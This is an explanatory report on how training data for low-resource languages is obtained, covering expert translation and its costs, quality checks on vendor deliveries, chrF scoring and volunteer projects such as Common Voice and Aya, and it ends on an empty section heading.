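# Human Annotation and Automatic Data Expansion for Multilingual AI: Cost, Limits of Scale and Crowdsourcing

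## Training data in many languages and the two ways of getting more of it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a language from examples of it. English has plenty, including web pages, books, forum threads and large collections of questions with good answers, but most other languages have few. Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026), which draws on the Ethnologue catalogue, counts more than 7,000 living languages, including some that nobody now speaks from childhood but that a community still identifies with. Developers who want a model to work in a smaller language can get more examples from people or from software. People can write, translate or label them, but this is slow and usually paid work. Software can generate them in bulk, but it makes mistakes that the developers may miss if none of them reads the language.

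### What a model learns at each stage

Training runs in stages, which differ in how much data they consume and in what people can usefully add.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a word in an enormous body of text, and it gains most of its grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge this way. Nobody can write text to order on that scale, so people find existing text, scan it, check which language it is in and discard what is unusable. Even for a supplementary round of pretraining, meant to teach an existing model more languages, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) gathered about 600 million sentences of Bible translation, along with text from other sources, in *Omnilingual MT*.

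A pretrained model only continues text, so when given a question it may well add more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. These are usually instruction data, which are pairs of a request and a good answer. A typical request in *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) is "Write a recipe from the following list of ingredients". The smallest instruction set they compared has about 52,000 pairs, a number that people can write by hand, but few had done so in languages other than English. By their count, English made up 90% of the instruction data for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

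The last stage uses people's judgements. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers adjust the model to give answers of that kind more often. Other people mark requests and answers as harmful or harmless, and developers use these safety labels to teach the model what to refuse. Each item requires a decision instead of a page of writing, but the person deciding has to follow the answer closely and know what counts locally as an insult, a threat or bad medical advice. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) describes safety work as overwhelmingly English and cites evidence that models give more unsafe answers to prompts in other languages.

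### Low-resource languages and parallel text

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or labelled data, however many people speak it. Researchers use the term loosely. *ABAQUS* (2026) found it, or a similar one, in 4,789 papers, 6% of the main archive of computational linguistics, and found no consistent threshold of population or vitality for its use. Authors apply it to both Basque and Wixárika, an Indigenous language of Mexico, though the two are in very different positions. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) sorted languages into three groups, starting from a large collection of web text. Mandarin and Portuguese are in the high group, and Hindi, Bengali and Korean are in the middle one. The low group contains most of the world's languages, including Chichewa, Inuktitut and Guarani.

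For translation, a language's resources can be measured more precisely by its amount of parallel text, meaning sentences or documents paired with their translations. Alastruey and colleagues plotted translation quality against the number of such pairs for 1,560 languages. Quality rose clearly past 1 million pairs and shifted again at around 40,000, which is roughly a Bible plus one other source. They therefore call a language low-resource if it has between 40,000 and 1 million pairs, and extremely low-resource if it has between 1,000 and 40,000. However, some languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs are translated well, probably because they closely resemble a better-resourced language, and a few with over a million are translated badly, perhaps because the text is poor or all of one kind.

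### Scoring a translation with chrF

Most experiments on this subject report translation quality as a chrF or chrF++ score. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a machine's translation matches a reference translation written by a person.

Mukherjee and colleagues include the Welsh question *Wyt ti'n byw yma?*, "Do you live here?", among their test sentences. If one system translates it as "You live here" and another as "Do you stay here?", we can score each by counting how many of the reference translation's runs of one to six characters it shares. The runs start with single characters (d, o, y and so on), followed by pairs (do, oy, yo and so on). This example ignores spaces, capitals and punctuation, though real software keeps capitals and punctuation. The two bottom rows, for whole words and pairs of words, are used only in chrF++.

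| Run | In the reference | Shared by "You live here" | Shared by "Do you stay here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 characters | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 characters | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 characters | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 characters | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 characters | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 word | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 words | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Recall, R, is the share of the reference's runs that the translation contains, averaged over the rows. Precision, P, is the share of the translation's own runs that occur in the reference, averaged the same way. The score combines them so that recall counts double:

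chrF = 100 × 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

Every n-gram in "You live here" occurs in the reference, so P is 1. R is the average of 11/13, 10/12, 9/11, 8/10, 7/9 and 6/8, or 0.804. The chrF score is therefore 83.7, and adding the two word rows gives a chrF++ score of 81.6. "Do you stay here" has as many characters as the reference, so its P and R are equal. It scores 35.7 on chrF and 40.3 on chrF++.

The translation that turned a question into a statement scores higher than a sentence that many English speakers in Scotland or India would use to ask exactly this question. Such misleading scores partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, and Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, found that matching runs of characters tracks human ratings better than matching whole words, with an average correlation of 0.574 against 0.526. Adding single words and word pairs to the character matching raised the correlation to 0.585.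 Those tests covered only translation into English and Russian. Alastruey and colleagues say that chrF++ fails to capture whether a translation conveys the meaning, so a gain of a point or two on it deserves some suspicion.

### How many languages models serve

Developers' own figures for language coverage are hard to compare. According to *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), Google pretrained its open model Gemma 3 on more than 140 languages but promises ready support for only about 35, while Alibaba reports 201 languages and dialects for Qwen3.5.

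Mukherjee and colleagues asked five leading models, in 20 different wordings, to list the languages they support, and had each model write a sentence in every language it listed. A language identification program then checked the sentences. Across all the wordings, GPT-5.4 listed 187 languages and wrote a recognisable sentence in 134 of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 also listed 187 and wrote one in 140. Only 25 languages for GPT-5.4 and 33 for Claude Opus 4.6 passed under every wording. Even a sentence that is recognisable as Wolof can be bad Wolof. GPT-5.4 was the best of the five at translation, with an average chrF++ of 45.46 into English and 35.44 out of it across some 200 languages. When the models could not do a task, they seldom declined and instead answered badly.

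Alastruey and colleagues set a stricter standard. They estimated how well their own system, built to cover 1,600 languages, conveys the meaning of Bible verses when translating them into English. They graded the translations as good for about 130 languages. About 440 were passable, meaning that the core of a sentence usually comes through, compared with 221 for NLLB-200, Meta's earlier system. Writing in these languages is harder than understanding them. Beyond the first 300 to 400 languages, the other models in the comparison produced close to random output. The grades are rough because they rest on an automatic metric and one unusual book. Still, this test and the looser test of producing a recognisable sentence both give a count near 130, just under 2% of the world's languages.

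Counted in people, the shortage looks different. Alastruey and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the world's population use one of the 200 most common languages as a first or second language. Yet the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), a pledge with 60 signatories, puts the number of people whose languages today's models underrepresent at 3.4 billion. Both figures can hold if some very large languages are badly served, and Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann (2025), in *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor*, found this for Swahili, which scored poorly despite its many speakers. (Their benchmark used only ten test items per model, task and language, so small differences in it mean little.)

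### Human work, automatic expansion and mixtures of the two

Experts or a crowd can do the human work. In expert annotation, paid professionals such as translators and linguists label, write or translate data under written guidelines, and their work is reviewed. Crowdsourcing spreads the same work over many volunteers or paid non-specialists who speak the language.

Automatic data expansion makes or enlarges training data by machine. Some authors call it data augmentation or data boosting, which is unrelated to the boosting algorithm in statistics. The obvious method is to translate English data into the target language. Back-translation starts with real text in the target language instead. For example, a developer machine-translates Wolof text into French, then trains a French-to-Wolof system on the pairs. The translation errors are then in the French, and the system learns to produce Wolof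 from genuine text. A developer can also use a teacher model, a stronger model whose outputs are used to train another, to write Wolof directly.

Singh and colleagues used both methods in one project. Fluent speakers wrote or corrected 204,114 pairs of requests and answers. The project also produced 513 million pairs, about 2,500 times as many, by translating existing datasets and putting them into templates. This automatic expansion still relied on people, since fluent speakers wrote the templates.

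A single case shows how the results differ in kind. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports the foundation's warning that a model could take a pregnant woman in Malawi, who is saying that her water has broken, to mean that she has "thrown away water". Start from an English pair on the subject. The request is "My water just broke. What should I do?" and the answer is "Call your obstetrician, then head to the hospital." These are invented but realistic versions of it in Chichewa, the most widely spoken language of Malawi, put back into English word for word:

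| Route | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker writes afresh on the topic | I have thrown away water but the pains have not come. Do I wait? | Do not wait. Go to the health centre now and take a relative with you. |
| A professional translates | I have just thrown away water. What should I do? | Telephone your pregnancy doctor, then go to the hospital. |
| A machine translates | My water has just smashed. What should I do? | Telephone your *obstetrician*, then the head to the hospital. |
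| A teacher model writes | I am pregnant and my water has come out. What steps should I take? | Stay calm. It is important to contact a health professional as soon as possible. |

The translator's version gets the idiom right, but the answer still assumes that the woman has her own obstetrician. This is translationese, the unnatural style and foreign frame of reference of translated text, and even good translators produce it. The machine translation gets the idiom wrong and leaves a word in English. Individual lines of the teacher model's pair are harder to fault, but the pair is bland, and its Chichewa can be no better than the teacher's. The speaker's version is the only one that sounds like something a woman in Malawi would ask, and the only one that required a person to think of a question.

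Real machine translations go wrong in less striking ways. Mukherjee and colleagues used NLLB-200 to translate their English test instructions into about 200 languages. In Asturian, "Translate the following text to English" became *La traducción del testu siguiente al inglés*, "The translation of the following text into English", which is a noun phrase rather than a command. The instruction is in Indonesian in the Acehnese prompt and still in English in the Bugis prompt. A developer who reads none of these languages could miss such errors. An automatic estimate of translation quality (higher is better) averaged 0.82 for languages in the second-richest of six resource classes and 0.49 for those in the poorest.

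Many projects therefore combine human and machine work. People correct machine drafts, or check a sample of them and discard the rest. They also write seed data, a small, carefully made dataset used to start building a system for a language, and machines then generate more data from it. The supply of suitable people limits this work as much as money does. Alastruey and colleagues note that in many underserved communities the older generation speaks the language fully but often doesn't know English, while younger people who know English are less sure of the language. Their project sometimes had translators work from Spanish instead, for instance into Mískito and K'iche'.

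With limited money and few available speakers, a project has to decide which work to give to people and which to machines. A fluent speaker could spend an hour writing one new example, repairing several bad ones, or judging a few dozen. The best choice depends on what the hour costs and how much the work changes the model.

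## Expert annotation: how it is done, what it costs and where it stops growing

Expert annotation is the most careful way to make data in a new language, and usually the most expensive. Developers generally go through a translation or annotation company, called a vendor, which finds and pays the experts and delivers the finished work. Many steps in these projects exist because the developer cannot read the data it is buying.

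### From source text to delivery

MeDLEy is the seed dataset that Alastruey and colleagues commissioned at Meta for their 1,600-language system. It contains professional translations of the same short texts into 109 low-resource languages.

The team first needed texts to translate. Meta's earlier seed corpus, NLLB-Seed, consists of about 6,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) describes faults in these sentences. One has "1945 and 1946 prospectively" where the writer meant "respectively". Another breaks off after "ca." A third reads "The first genetically modified ornamentals commercialized altered color", which the Italian and Spanish translators interpreted differently. Translators have to resolve these problems again for each language. Alastruey and colleagues classed 54% of the texts in NLLB-Seed as difficult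 to translate, against about 10% of their own.

For MeDLEy, linguists wrote 606 new paragraphs of two to five sentences in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. Each linguist received a type of text and a few grammatical features to include, and could drop a feature that made the paragraph sound forced. After the first 254 paragraphs, the linguists reported that some features did not suit some types of text. The team ruled out those combinations and cut the number of features per paragraph from five to four.

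Each paragraph also has a note on its context, because languages differ in what they require speakers to specify, and without the note a translator would often have to guess. English "we" may or may not include the listener, whereas Indonesian uses *kita* if it does and *kami* if it doesn't. Indonesian uses *dia* for both "he" and "she". The linguists translated their own paragraphs into English, and professional translators then corrected machine drafts to produce versions in seven other widely spoken languages, including French, Swahili and Indonesian. Translators into the 109 languages could work from whichever version they liked.

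Vendors recruited these translators, who had to be native speakers of the target language and have the equivalent of C2, the top level on the European scale for language learners, in the source language. Meta banned AI tools altogether for this last step.

Other projects have tested candidates before hiring them. Meta's *No Language Left Behind* (2022) produced NLLB-200 and FLORES-200, a test set in some 200 languages. It required translators to have two to three years of experience in the language pair if they had a relevant degree and three to five if they did not, and to take a translation test every 18 months. The 35 professional translators who graded Russian translations for *Beyond Prompts* (2026) first had to correct a machine translation, which meant studying the context and checking the facts in the source, and then pass an interview. They were also trained in the grading scheme,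 with examples of each type of error.

Guidelines alone seldom settle how to write a language that has few formal texts. Before the main work on FLORES-200, the translators and a separate company's reviewers agreed on script, spelling, loanwords and newly coined terms. All the translators for a language then translated the same 200 sentences. The reviewers reported each error with its type and severity, and the translators could contest the report. After this trial, they translated the full set of about 3,000 sentences. Ten languages needed retranslation, down from 45 in the previous edition, which had no trial round.

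A second person then checks or repeats the work. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes how a different translator at the same company edited each translation before another company scored it. In labelling and similar tasks, the second person often does the task from scratch. *Human + AI*, by Rajgarhia, Mukherji and colleagues (2025), describes the routine at Centific, an annotation company. Two annotators commonly do the same task, and if their versions differ too much, a third person picks the better one, sometimes with small corrections. A reviewer then accepts the result, fixes it or sends it back to the pool for another annotator. Reviewers are more experienced and cost more, so the company employs one for every two or three annotators.

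Two careful people should mostly choose the same label, so comparing their choices is a good test of label quality. This works less well for translations, because two good translators seldom write identical sentences. For an early Nepali and Sinhala test set, *The FLoRes Evaluation Datasets for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2019) reports that the team filtered out pairs of translations that scored below 15 or above 90 out of 100 for similarity. A near-perfect match may mean that both translators copied from the same translation program.

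The last step is a review of the whole delivery. The FLORES-200 reviewers scored a 20% sample for each language and passed it if it scored at least 90 out of 100. Errors can remain after this review. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) describes the corrections that the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and Zulu data still needed after passing. The process is also slow, taking 119 days for an average language, 42 of them for translation, and 287 days for the hardest, such as Sicilian and Buginese.

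Training data gets less thorough checks than test data. Meta skipped the final human review for NLLB-Seed. For MeDLEy, both the vendors and Meta checked the translations, including whether they preserved paragraph breaks, digits, emojis and quotation marks, which a developer can verify without knowing the language.

### What experts charge

Public contracts are the best evidence of translation prices because the company is committed to the price. In Washington State's contract for written translation, Lingualinx's *Pricing Sheet* (2025) lists 19 US cents a word, Dynamic Language Center's *Pricing Sheet* (2025) lists 21 and Avantpage's *Pricing Sheet* (2025) lists 27. The trade publication Slator found an average of 21 cents in an older survey of US federal price lists for ten widely used languages.

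Rarer languages cost somewhat more. In another public contract, the translation company Hanna (2025) charges 13 cents a word for Spanish, 16 for twelve other common languages, including Somali and Swahili, and 19 for all others. Latin American Translators Network's *Pricing*, an undated Maine price list, gives 19 cents for the state's eight most common foreign languages and 22 for all others. Linguistica in South Carolina has the lowest contract prices, at 8 cents for Spanish and 10 for Hanna's twelve common languages. However, a price for "all other languages" doesn't prove that the company could find a translator for each of them, and a state agency is unlikely ever to order a translation into a language like Buginese.

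Researchers have paid both much less and much more. The freelancers who translated test questions into African languages for *Bridging the Gap* (2024) earned 2.37 cents a word, or at least 8.75 dollars an hour. That is above the average wage in South Africa, where people speak four of the eight languages. The project chose translators based on their self-reported language skills and their record on a freelancing site, and let them use machine translation if they checked the output. Marmonier and colleagues estimated that a full professional translation of the 136,656-word seed corpus into French would cost about 50,000 euros, or about 37 euro cents a word, which they called prohibitive.

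AI companies also hire language specialists by the hour. The listings tracker AITraining.jobs, in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), counted 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms on 5 December 2026. The median was 50 dollars an hour and the typical range was 35 to 150. These figures cover coding, law and medicine as well as languages, so they are a poor guide to translators' pay. AITraining.jobs' *Swedish Team Lead at SuperAnnotate* lists up to 60 dollars an hour for overseeing quality in Swedish, a language with plenty of data and well-paid speakers. For roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that the best-paying platform typically advertised over four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Workers may earn less than these advertised rates.

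The cost of labelling depends as much on the number of people who label each item as on the hourly rate. In the conference tutorial *Low-resource High-Impact*, Artemova, Burchell and colleagues (2026) work out a budget for labelling 1,000 short texts by emotion. They add 100 control texts with known answers and have five people label every text, which makes 5,500 judgements. If each person labels 100 texts an hour and earns 50 dollars an hour, the labelling costs 2,750 dollars, of which 2,200 pays for the second to fifth labels on each text.

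Transcribing speech can cost more in a poor country than in a rich one. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) followed ten transcribers for a month as they corrected automatic transcripts of 53 hours of Bambara, a language of Mali. Working at home with power cuts and poor internet, the transcribers needed 36 hours of labour per hour of audio, assuming eight-hour days. Three of them, observed for a day, worked at a rate of about 30 hours per hour of audio. Professional transcription of English takes 3 to 6 hours per hour of audio and costs 90 to 180 dollars in the United States.

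All nine transcribers who answered a survey had university degrees, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years, because schools in Mali teach in French. At 8.75 dollars an hour, the minimum rate in *Bridging the Gap*, transcribing an hour of Bambara audio would cost 260 to 315 dollars, roughly double the American price for English. Most speech recognition systems need several hundred hours of transcribed audio. Transcribing three hundred would cost 79,000 to 95,000 dollars and take ten people about half a year.

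### A cost model

The cost of translating the same text into many languages is roughly:

total = L × (F + W × p × (1 + r))

L is the number of languages, W is the number of words to translate into each, and p is the price per word. r is the cost of review as a share of that price. F is the fixed cost of starting on a language, which includes finding people, agreeing on spelling, running a trial round and checking the delivery.

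For low-resource languages, a reasonable value for p is 19 cents, Hanna's price for everything outside the common languages. The value of r is less certain. Avantpage charges 3 cents a word to proofread an existing translation, 11% of its translation price. In Language Link's *Pricing Sheet* (2025), which covers urgent work, proofreading and translating both cost 29 cents a word, so a full review would double the bill. If r is one third, an assumed value between these two, a reviewed word costs 25.3 cents.

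MeDLEy's 606 paragraphs come to about 34,000 words if they average 56 words each, or 3.7 million words of translation across 109 languages. The table leaves out the fixed cost for now and also includes 1,600 languages, the number that Alastruey and colleagues set out to cover. The top row uses the freelance rate from *Bridging the Gap* with no separate review, and the bottom row uses Language Link's prices.

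| Price per word | 34,000 words in 109 languages | 34,000 words in 1,600 languages | 1 million words in 1,600 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 cents, no review | $88,000 | $1.3 million | $38 million |
| 19 cents, plus a third for review | $0.94 million | $13.8 million | $405 million |
| 29 cents, doubled by review | $2.1 million | $31.6 million | $928 million |

The cost in the top row is low partly because it includes some machine translation. The figure in the middle row may be too low. It gives about 35,000 dollars for the French seed corpus, but Marmonier and colleagues expected to pay 50,000 euros, even though translators from English into French are easy to find.

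I have found no published figure for F, the fixed cost of opening a language. If opening a language takes 40 hours of a specialist's time at 60 dollars an hour, F is 2,400 dollars. That adds 28% to the cost of a 34,000-word dataset, which is 8,600 dollars per language at the middle price, but only 1% to the cost of a million words. A project that collects a little text in each of very many languages therefore spends a good part of its money on start-up, which would come to 3.8 million dollars for 1,600 languages.

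At the average FLORES-200 length of 21 words, a million words is about 48,000 sentences, just above the 40,000 pairs at which Alastruey and colleagues saw translation quality shift. Their next threshold, 1 million pairs, would take 21 million words and cost 5.3 million dollars per language, or 8.5 billion dollars for 1,600 languages. These thresholds may overstate how much expert data is needed, since they come from existing parallel text of mixed quality and a careful translation may well be worth more than a scraped one. Even so, nobody is likely to pay professionals for data on that scale.

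The largest AI companies could afford 405 million dollars, but the number of available translators would limit how quickly they could spend it. FLORES-200 has about 63,000 words per language, which took 42 days on average to translate, or about 1,500 words a day. At that pace, a million words would take almost two years. A larger team could finish sooner in languages that have enough translators.

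### Limits that money does not remove

Many languages have very few qualified translators, and some have none. The FLORES-200 team wanted reviewers with a translation degree and at least five years' experience. In many languages it could barely find any, so it accepted people with degrees in linguistics or African studies, or with no degree but more than ten years of commercial work. The translation industry rarely handles these languages, and the team often had to look for new translators and reviewers repeatedly. The vendor for *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) hired linguists for rare language pairs when it had no professional graders.

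Checks that require different people are also weaker when the team is small. *Machine Translation for Nko* (2023) describes a project for NKo, a written standard for the Manding languages of West Africa. The software limited who could copyedit a translation, and the team was too small to follow the workflow under that rule. The team therefore created an additional account for its two most experienced translators so that they could do a third round of copyediting.

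Higher pay can attract speakers who have other jobs, and money can train new translators, but this takes years. Diarra and colleagues' transcribers mastered the software after two hours of training, but their limited practice in reading and writing Bambara slowed them down. *EnSiTa* (2026), a set of parallel texts in English, Sinhala and Tamil, needed more than 110 translators over three years, even though Sinhala and Tamil have millions of readers. For the Sinhala–Tamil part, the team matched the two sets of translations from English and refined the result further only where it had translators who knew both languages.

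Translating from English is another constraint. Developers like an English source because their own staff can read and edit it. Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) chose English for this reason when they built *SMOL*, a dataset of professional translations into 115 languages. They acknowledge that few translators into these languages are fluent in English, that translating from it invites translationese, and that English sources leave out topics specific to the local culture. When Alastruey and colleagues commissioned a test set from several vendors, those that worked only from English charged more, delivered worse translations and left a significant amount of the work undone. Using French, Indonesian, Swahili and Spanish as source languages made it easier to find translators, while German and Hindi helped less.

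Marmonier and colleagues made their French corpus for the same reason. Translators into Occitan or Picard are far more likely to be native speakers of French than of English, and speakers of these languages already use French for most technical subjects. But using another source language adds a round of translation, which costs money and can introduce errors. A MeDLEy paragraph that began in Mandarin may pass through English and then Swahili before it reaches its final language. Fewer of the developer's staff can then compare the result with the text the translator worked from.

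A team also cannot try a different source text after the translators have finished because, as Caswell and colleagues point out, the budget is gone. An engineer who dislikes a program's output can change a setting and run it again. Caswell and colleagues first tested their method of choosing sentences on nine languages with more data, including Catalan and Icelandic, by treating them as though they had little, but they doubted how far the results would carry over to languages that really have little. They also mistakenly sent out some documents for the Indian languages that were too repetitive to meet their own standard, and the translators translated them anyway.

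### Checking a language that nobody on the team reads

One provider, which had worked with Google for years, delivered the translations for SMOL, in more languages than any team could read. Caswell and colleagues started with checks that need no knowledge of the language. They looked for duplicate translations and for translations that were unusually long or short for their source, and they compared the deliveries with the output of Google Translate, which the translators had been told not to use. These checks flagged very few languages.

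A translator paid by the word has a reason to use a machine, because it saves time. Hanna takes 46% off its Spanish price if the client allows AI, and 31.5% off for the rarest group of languages, which gives some idea of how much time. If the translator doesn't tell the client, the client pays the expert price for text with a machine's vocabulary and mistakes, and then trains a model on it. Comparing the work with Google Translate's output catches only plain copying from that program, in languages it covers. It would probably miss someone who used a chatbot or reworked the draft. Programs that write these languages have improved since, and translators now have more to choose from.

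The researchers then looked at the text and found problems that the software had missed. Several deliveries, especially in West African languages, used fonts that do not follow Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. With such a font, a translator may type the code for ô and see a different letter. The page looks right to the translator, but a model trained on the codes learns the wrong letter. The Santali text in Latin script used non-standard spelling. Caswell and colleagues had both faults corrected, then ran a language identification program on every segment. It identified about 95% of the languages correctly and confused the rest only with close relatives, such as Bambara with Dyula or Libyan Arabic with Egyptian.

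Some spelling inconsistencies cannot be corrected because speakers have not agreed on a norm. SMOL's translators into Mooré, a language of Burkina Faso, followed several different conventions, and Caswell and colleagues asked the community for advice before planning a standardised version. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) reports a similar problem with volunteers who translated sentences into Piedmontese, a language of northern Italy, and used accents inconsistently. A stricter reviewer is of little help in such cases, because the reviewer only adds one more preference. The inconsistency also distorts evaluation, since metrics such as chrF give a lower score to a correct translation that spells its words differently from the reference.

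None of these checks shows whether the text is good. Caswell and colleagues say that fluency was the main thing they could not check, because doing so takes either native speakers from outside the translation agency or a language model that is reliable in the language, and for some of the 115 languages they had neither. Alastruey and colleagues had a similar problem with MeDLEy. They relied mainly on outside vendors for both the translations and the quality control, and warn that errors may be more common in MeDLEy than in data for larger languages.

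A developer that can hire enough speakers can check a vendor's work independently. For *MENLO* (2025), a project on how native-like models sound, a vendor supplied three annotators in each of 47 languages. In 43 of those languages, the team also hired its own expert after a half-hour language interview, then compared the two sets of labels to find serious errors and blind spots.

The first delivery of SMOL's NKo translations had a wide variety of errors, although it came from the same provider as the rest of the dataset. Caswell and colleagues had the group behind *Machine Translation for Nko* retranslate all of it, and they say that the other languages would also benefit from an audit by community members who had no part in the translation.

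## Volunteers, paid crowds and community groups

The NKo speakers who retranslated part of SMOL were already building data for their own language. For many languages, people like them are the only workforce available. A developer can ask them to volunteer, pay them by the task through an online platform, work with an organisation they run, or pay a local partner to recruit them.

| Arrangement | Who works | Reward | Who checks the work | Who owns the result |
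|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open volunteer project (Common Voice) | Anyone who signs up | Recognition, and better tools for the language | Other volunteers | Usually nobody, because the data is in the public domain |
| Paid task platform (Prolific) | Strangers registered with the platform | A fee for each task | The client | The client |
| Community organisation (Masakhane) | Speakers with a stake in the language, often researchers | Authorship of papers, sometimes money | Members of the group | The group, which chooses the licence |
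| Paid local partnership (African Next Voices) | People recruited by a local organisation | Payment for recordings or transcripts | The local partner | Depends on the contract, often with an open licence |

### Speech from volunteers

Mozilla runs Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech. A volunteer reads a sentence aloud, and other volunteers listen to the clip and vote on whether it matches the text. Because the text exists before the recording, nobody has to do the slow transcription that Diarra and colleagues measured in Bambara.

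More than half a million people have contributed to Mozilla Common Voice, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In December 2025, the collection held 38,932 hours of speech in 289 languages, of which volunteers had approved 25,886 hours, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025).

The Pashto part grew especially fast, from 1.49 hours in June 2023 to 2,769 hours in December 2025, or 7% of all Common Voice recordings (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026, *From Scarcity to Scale*). Volunteers had approved only 35% of those hours, compared with 87% for Persian, and nearly 1.6 million Pashto clips, roughly 1,750 hours of speech, were still waiting for enough votes. If two listeners per clip are enough, clearing the backlog would take about 3,500 hours of listening. In that time, Diarra and colleagues' transcribers would have finished fewer than 100 hours of Bambara. Other languages have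 backlogs too. Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* for version 26.0 reports that about 25% of the read speech and about 40% of a newer collection of unscripted speech still need checking.

An open project cannot choose who turns up or how much each person records. For Pashto, Jahani and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.941, on a scale that is 0 if everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 if one person does everything. *Neyshekar* (2026) found that 64% of the Persian collection's 4,338 contributors had each recorded less than a minute. Recording among the rest was so uneven that 70 equally active speakers would have produced the same concentration.

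The mix of speakers matters because a speech recogniser works best on voices like those it was trained on. People in their twenties and thirties recorded 79% of the Pashto clips, while people aged sixty and over recorded less than 0.1%. Speakers gave no gender for 42% of clips, which makes it harder to check whether a recogniser works as well for women as for men.

### The Aya Dataset

Aya used volunteers to write instruction data in languages other than English. The research lab of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, ran the project for a year. Singh and colleagues report that 2,997 people from 119 countries registered and that they spoke 134 languages, counting dialects. More than two-thirds were between 18 and 35, 68% were men, and almost half used a phone. At first people could log in only through Discord, a chat service, but the organisers added Google accounts after finding that few people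 in some countries used Discord.

Contributors could write a new request and answer in their own language, ideally about their own culture, history or region. They could also edit pairs that another contributor or a machine had made, or rate pairs that others had written or edited. Each new pair went to other contributors for editing, and the edited version was then rated.

Contributors earned two points on a public leaderboard for writing a pair and up to three for editing one. Although editing could earn more, people wrote 138,844 of the 204,114 pairs in the final dataset from scratch and edited the other 65,270. The organisers kept an edited pair only if the contributor had changed at least five characters.

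Halfway through the project, the organisers added the Aya Score to the leaderboard. This score is the average rating that a person's pairs received from other contributors in the same language. Contributors then submitted more pairs and wrote noticeably longer answers, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Longer answers also don't prove that quality rose, because the accompanying guidelines urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Raters tended to approve longer pairs more often, but the correlation was only 0.27.

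Contributors were active on five days on average, although a small group kept going for much longer. The organisers required at least 50 contributions to include a language, and only 65 languages reached that number. Volunteers wrote or edited 14,597 pairs in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. Some languages outside the organisers' original list of 101, such as Wolof, attracted enough volunteers to be included.

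The median language had 15 contributors, and 12 languages had five or fewer. One person supplied all of the Zulu data and another all of the Sindhi data, although both languages have more than ten million speakers. The Zulu data therefore reflects one person's spelling, interests and idea of a good answer, and no second contributor edited it.

One contributor also submitted 3,684 entries in the wrong format in English, Somali and Arabic, a number equal to 1.8% of the dataset. Each entry had the beginning of a passage as the request and the rest as the answer, instead of a question and its answer. A model trained on these entries would practise continuing text, which it already learns in pretraining. A reviewer could have corrected the misunderstanding after reading this person's first ten entries, but the project had no systematic early check.

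Cohere's lab used the Aya data in 2024 to train Aya 101, a model for 101 languages. Aya 23 and Aya Expanse, both released later that year, covered only 23 languages. Much of Aya Expanse's training data came from teacher models. In 2026 the lab released Tiny Aya, a family of small models for about 70 languages.

### When a majority vote helps

If a project has several contributors in a language, it can have each of them label the same item and keep the most common answer. Suppose five people independently decide whether a message is a medical emergency, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

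10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four people are right. The vote raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%, and the table shows how the result changes with the number of people and their individual accuracy.

| People per item | Each right 45% of the time | Each right 70% | Each right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
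| 1 | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 43% | 78% | 97% |
| 5 | 41% | 84% | 99% |
| 9 | 38% | 90% | 99.9% |

A majority vote of nine people who are each right 70% of the time is as accurate as one person who is right 90% of the time. If a project can find such a person, it could pay them up to nine times as much per item as each of the nine without spending more. On items that most people get wrong, adding voters makes the result worse.

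When a language has only one contributor, as Zulu does in Aya, there can be no majority vote, and the data is only as good as that person's work. Adding contributors helps less than the table suggests if they make the same mistakes. Suppose five labellers grew up in a city and don't know idioms like "thrown away water". If 20% of messages contain such idioms, all five will mislabel those messages. If each labels 87.5% of the other messages correctly, each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority vote is right on only 79% of all messages. More labellers with the same background would not raise that above 80%.

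Agreement can be misleading here, since the five labellers would agree on every idiom they misread. Labellers may also make the same mistakes because they follow the same ambiguous guideline or use the same chatbot. If all five paste the message into one chatbot, they will probably return almost the same answer, and the vote will be no more accurate than the chatbot.

Voting also works better for labels than for written answers. Five people who answer the same request will write five different answers, so a project can only ask others to vote on whether each answer is acceptable, as Common Voice does with recordings.

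### Paid platforms and chatbots

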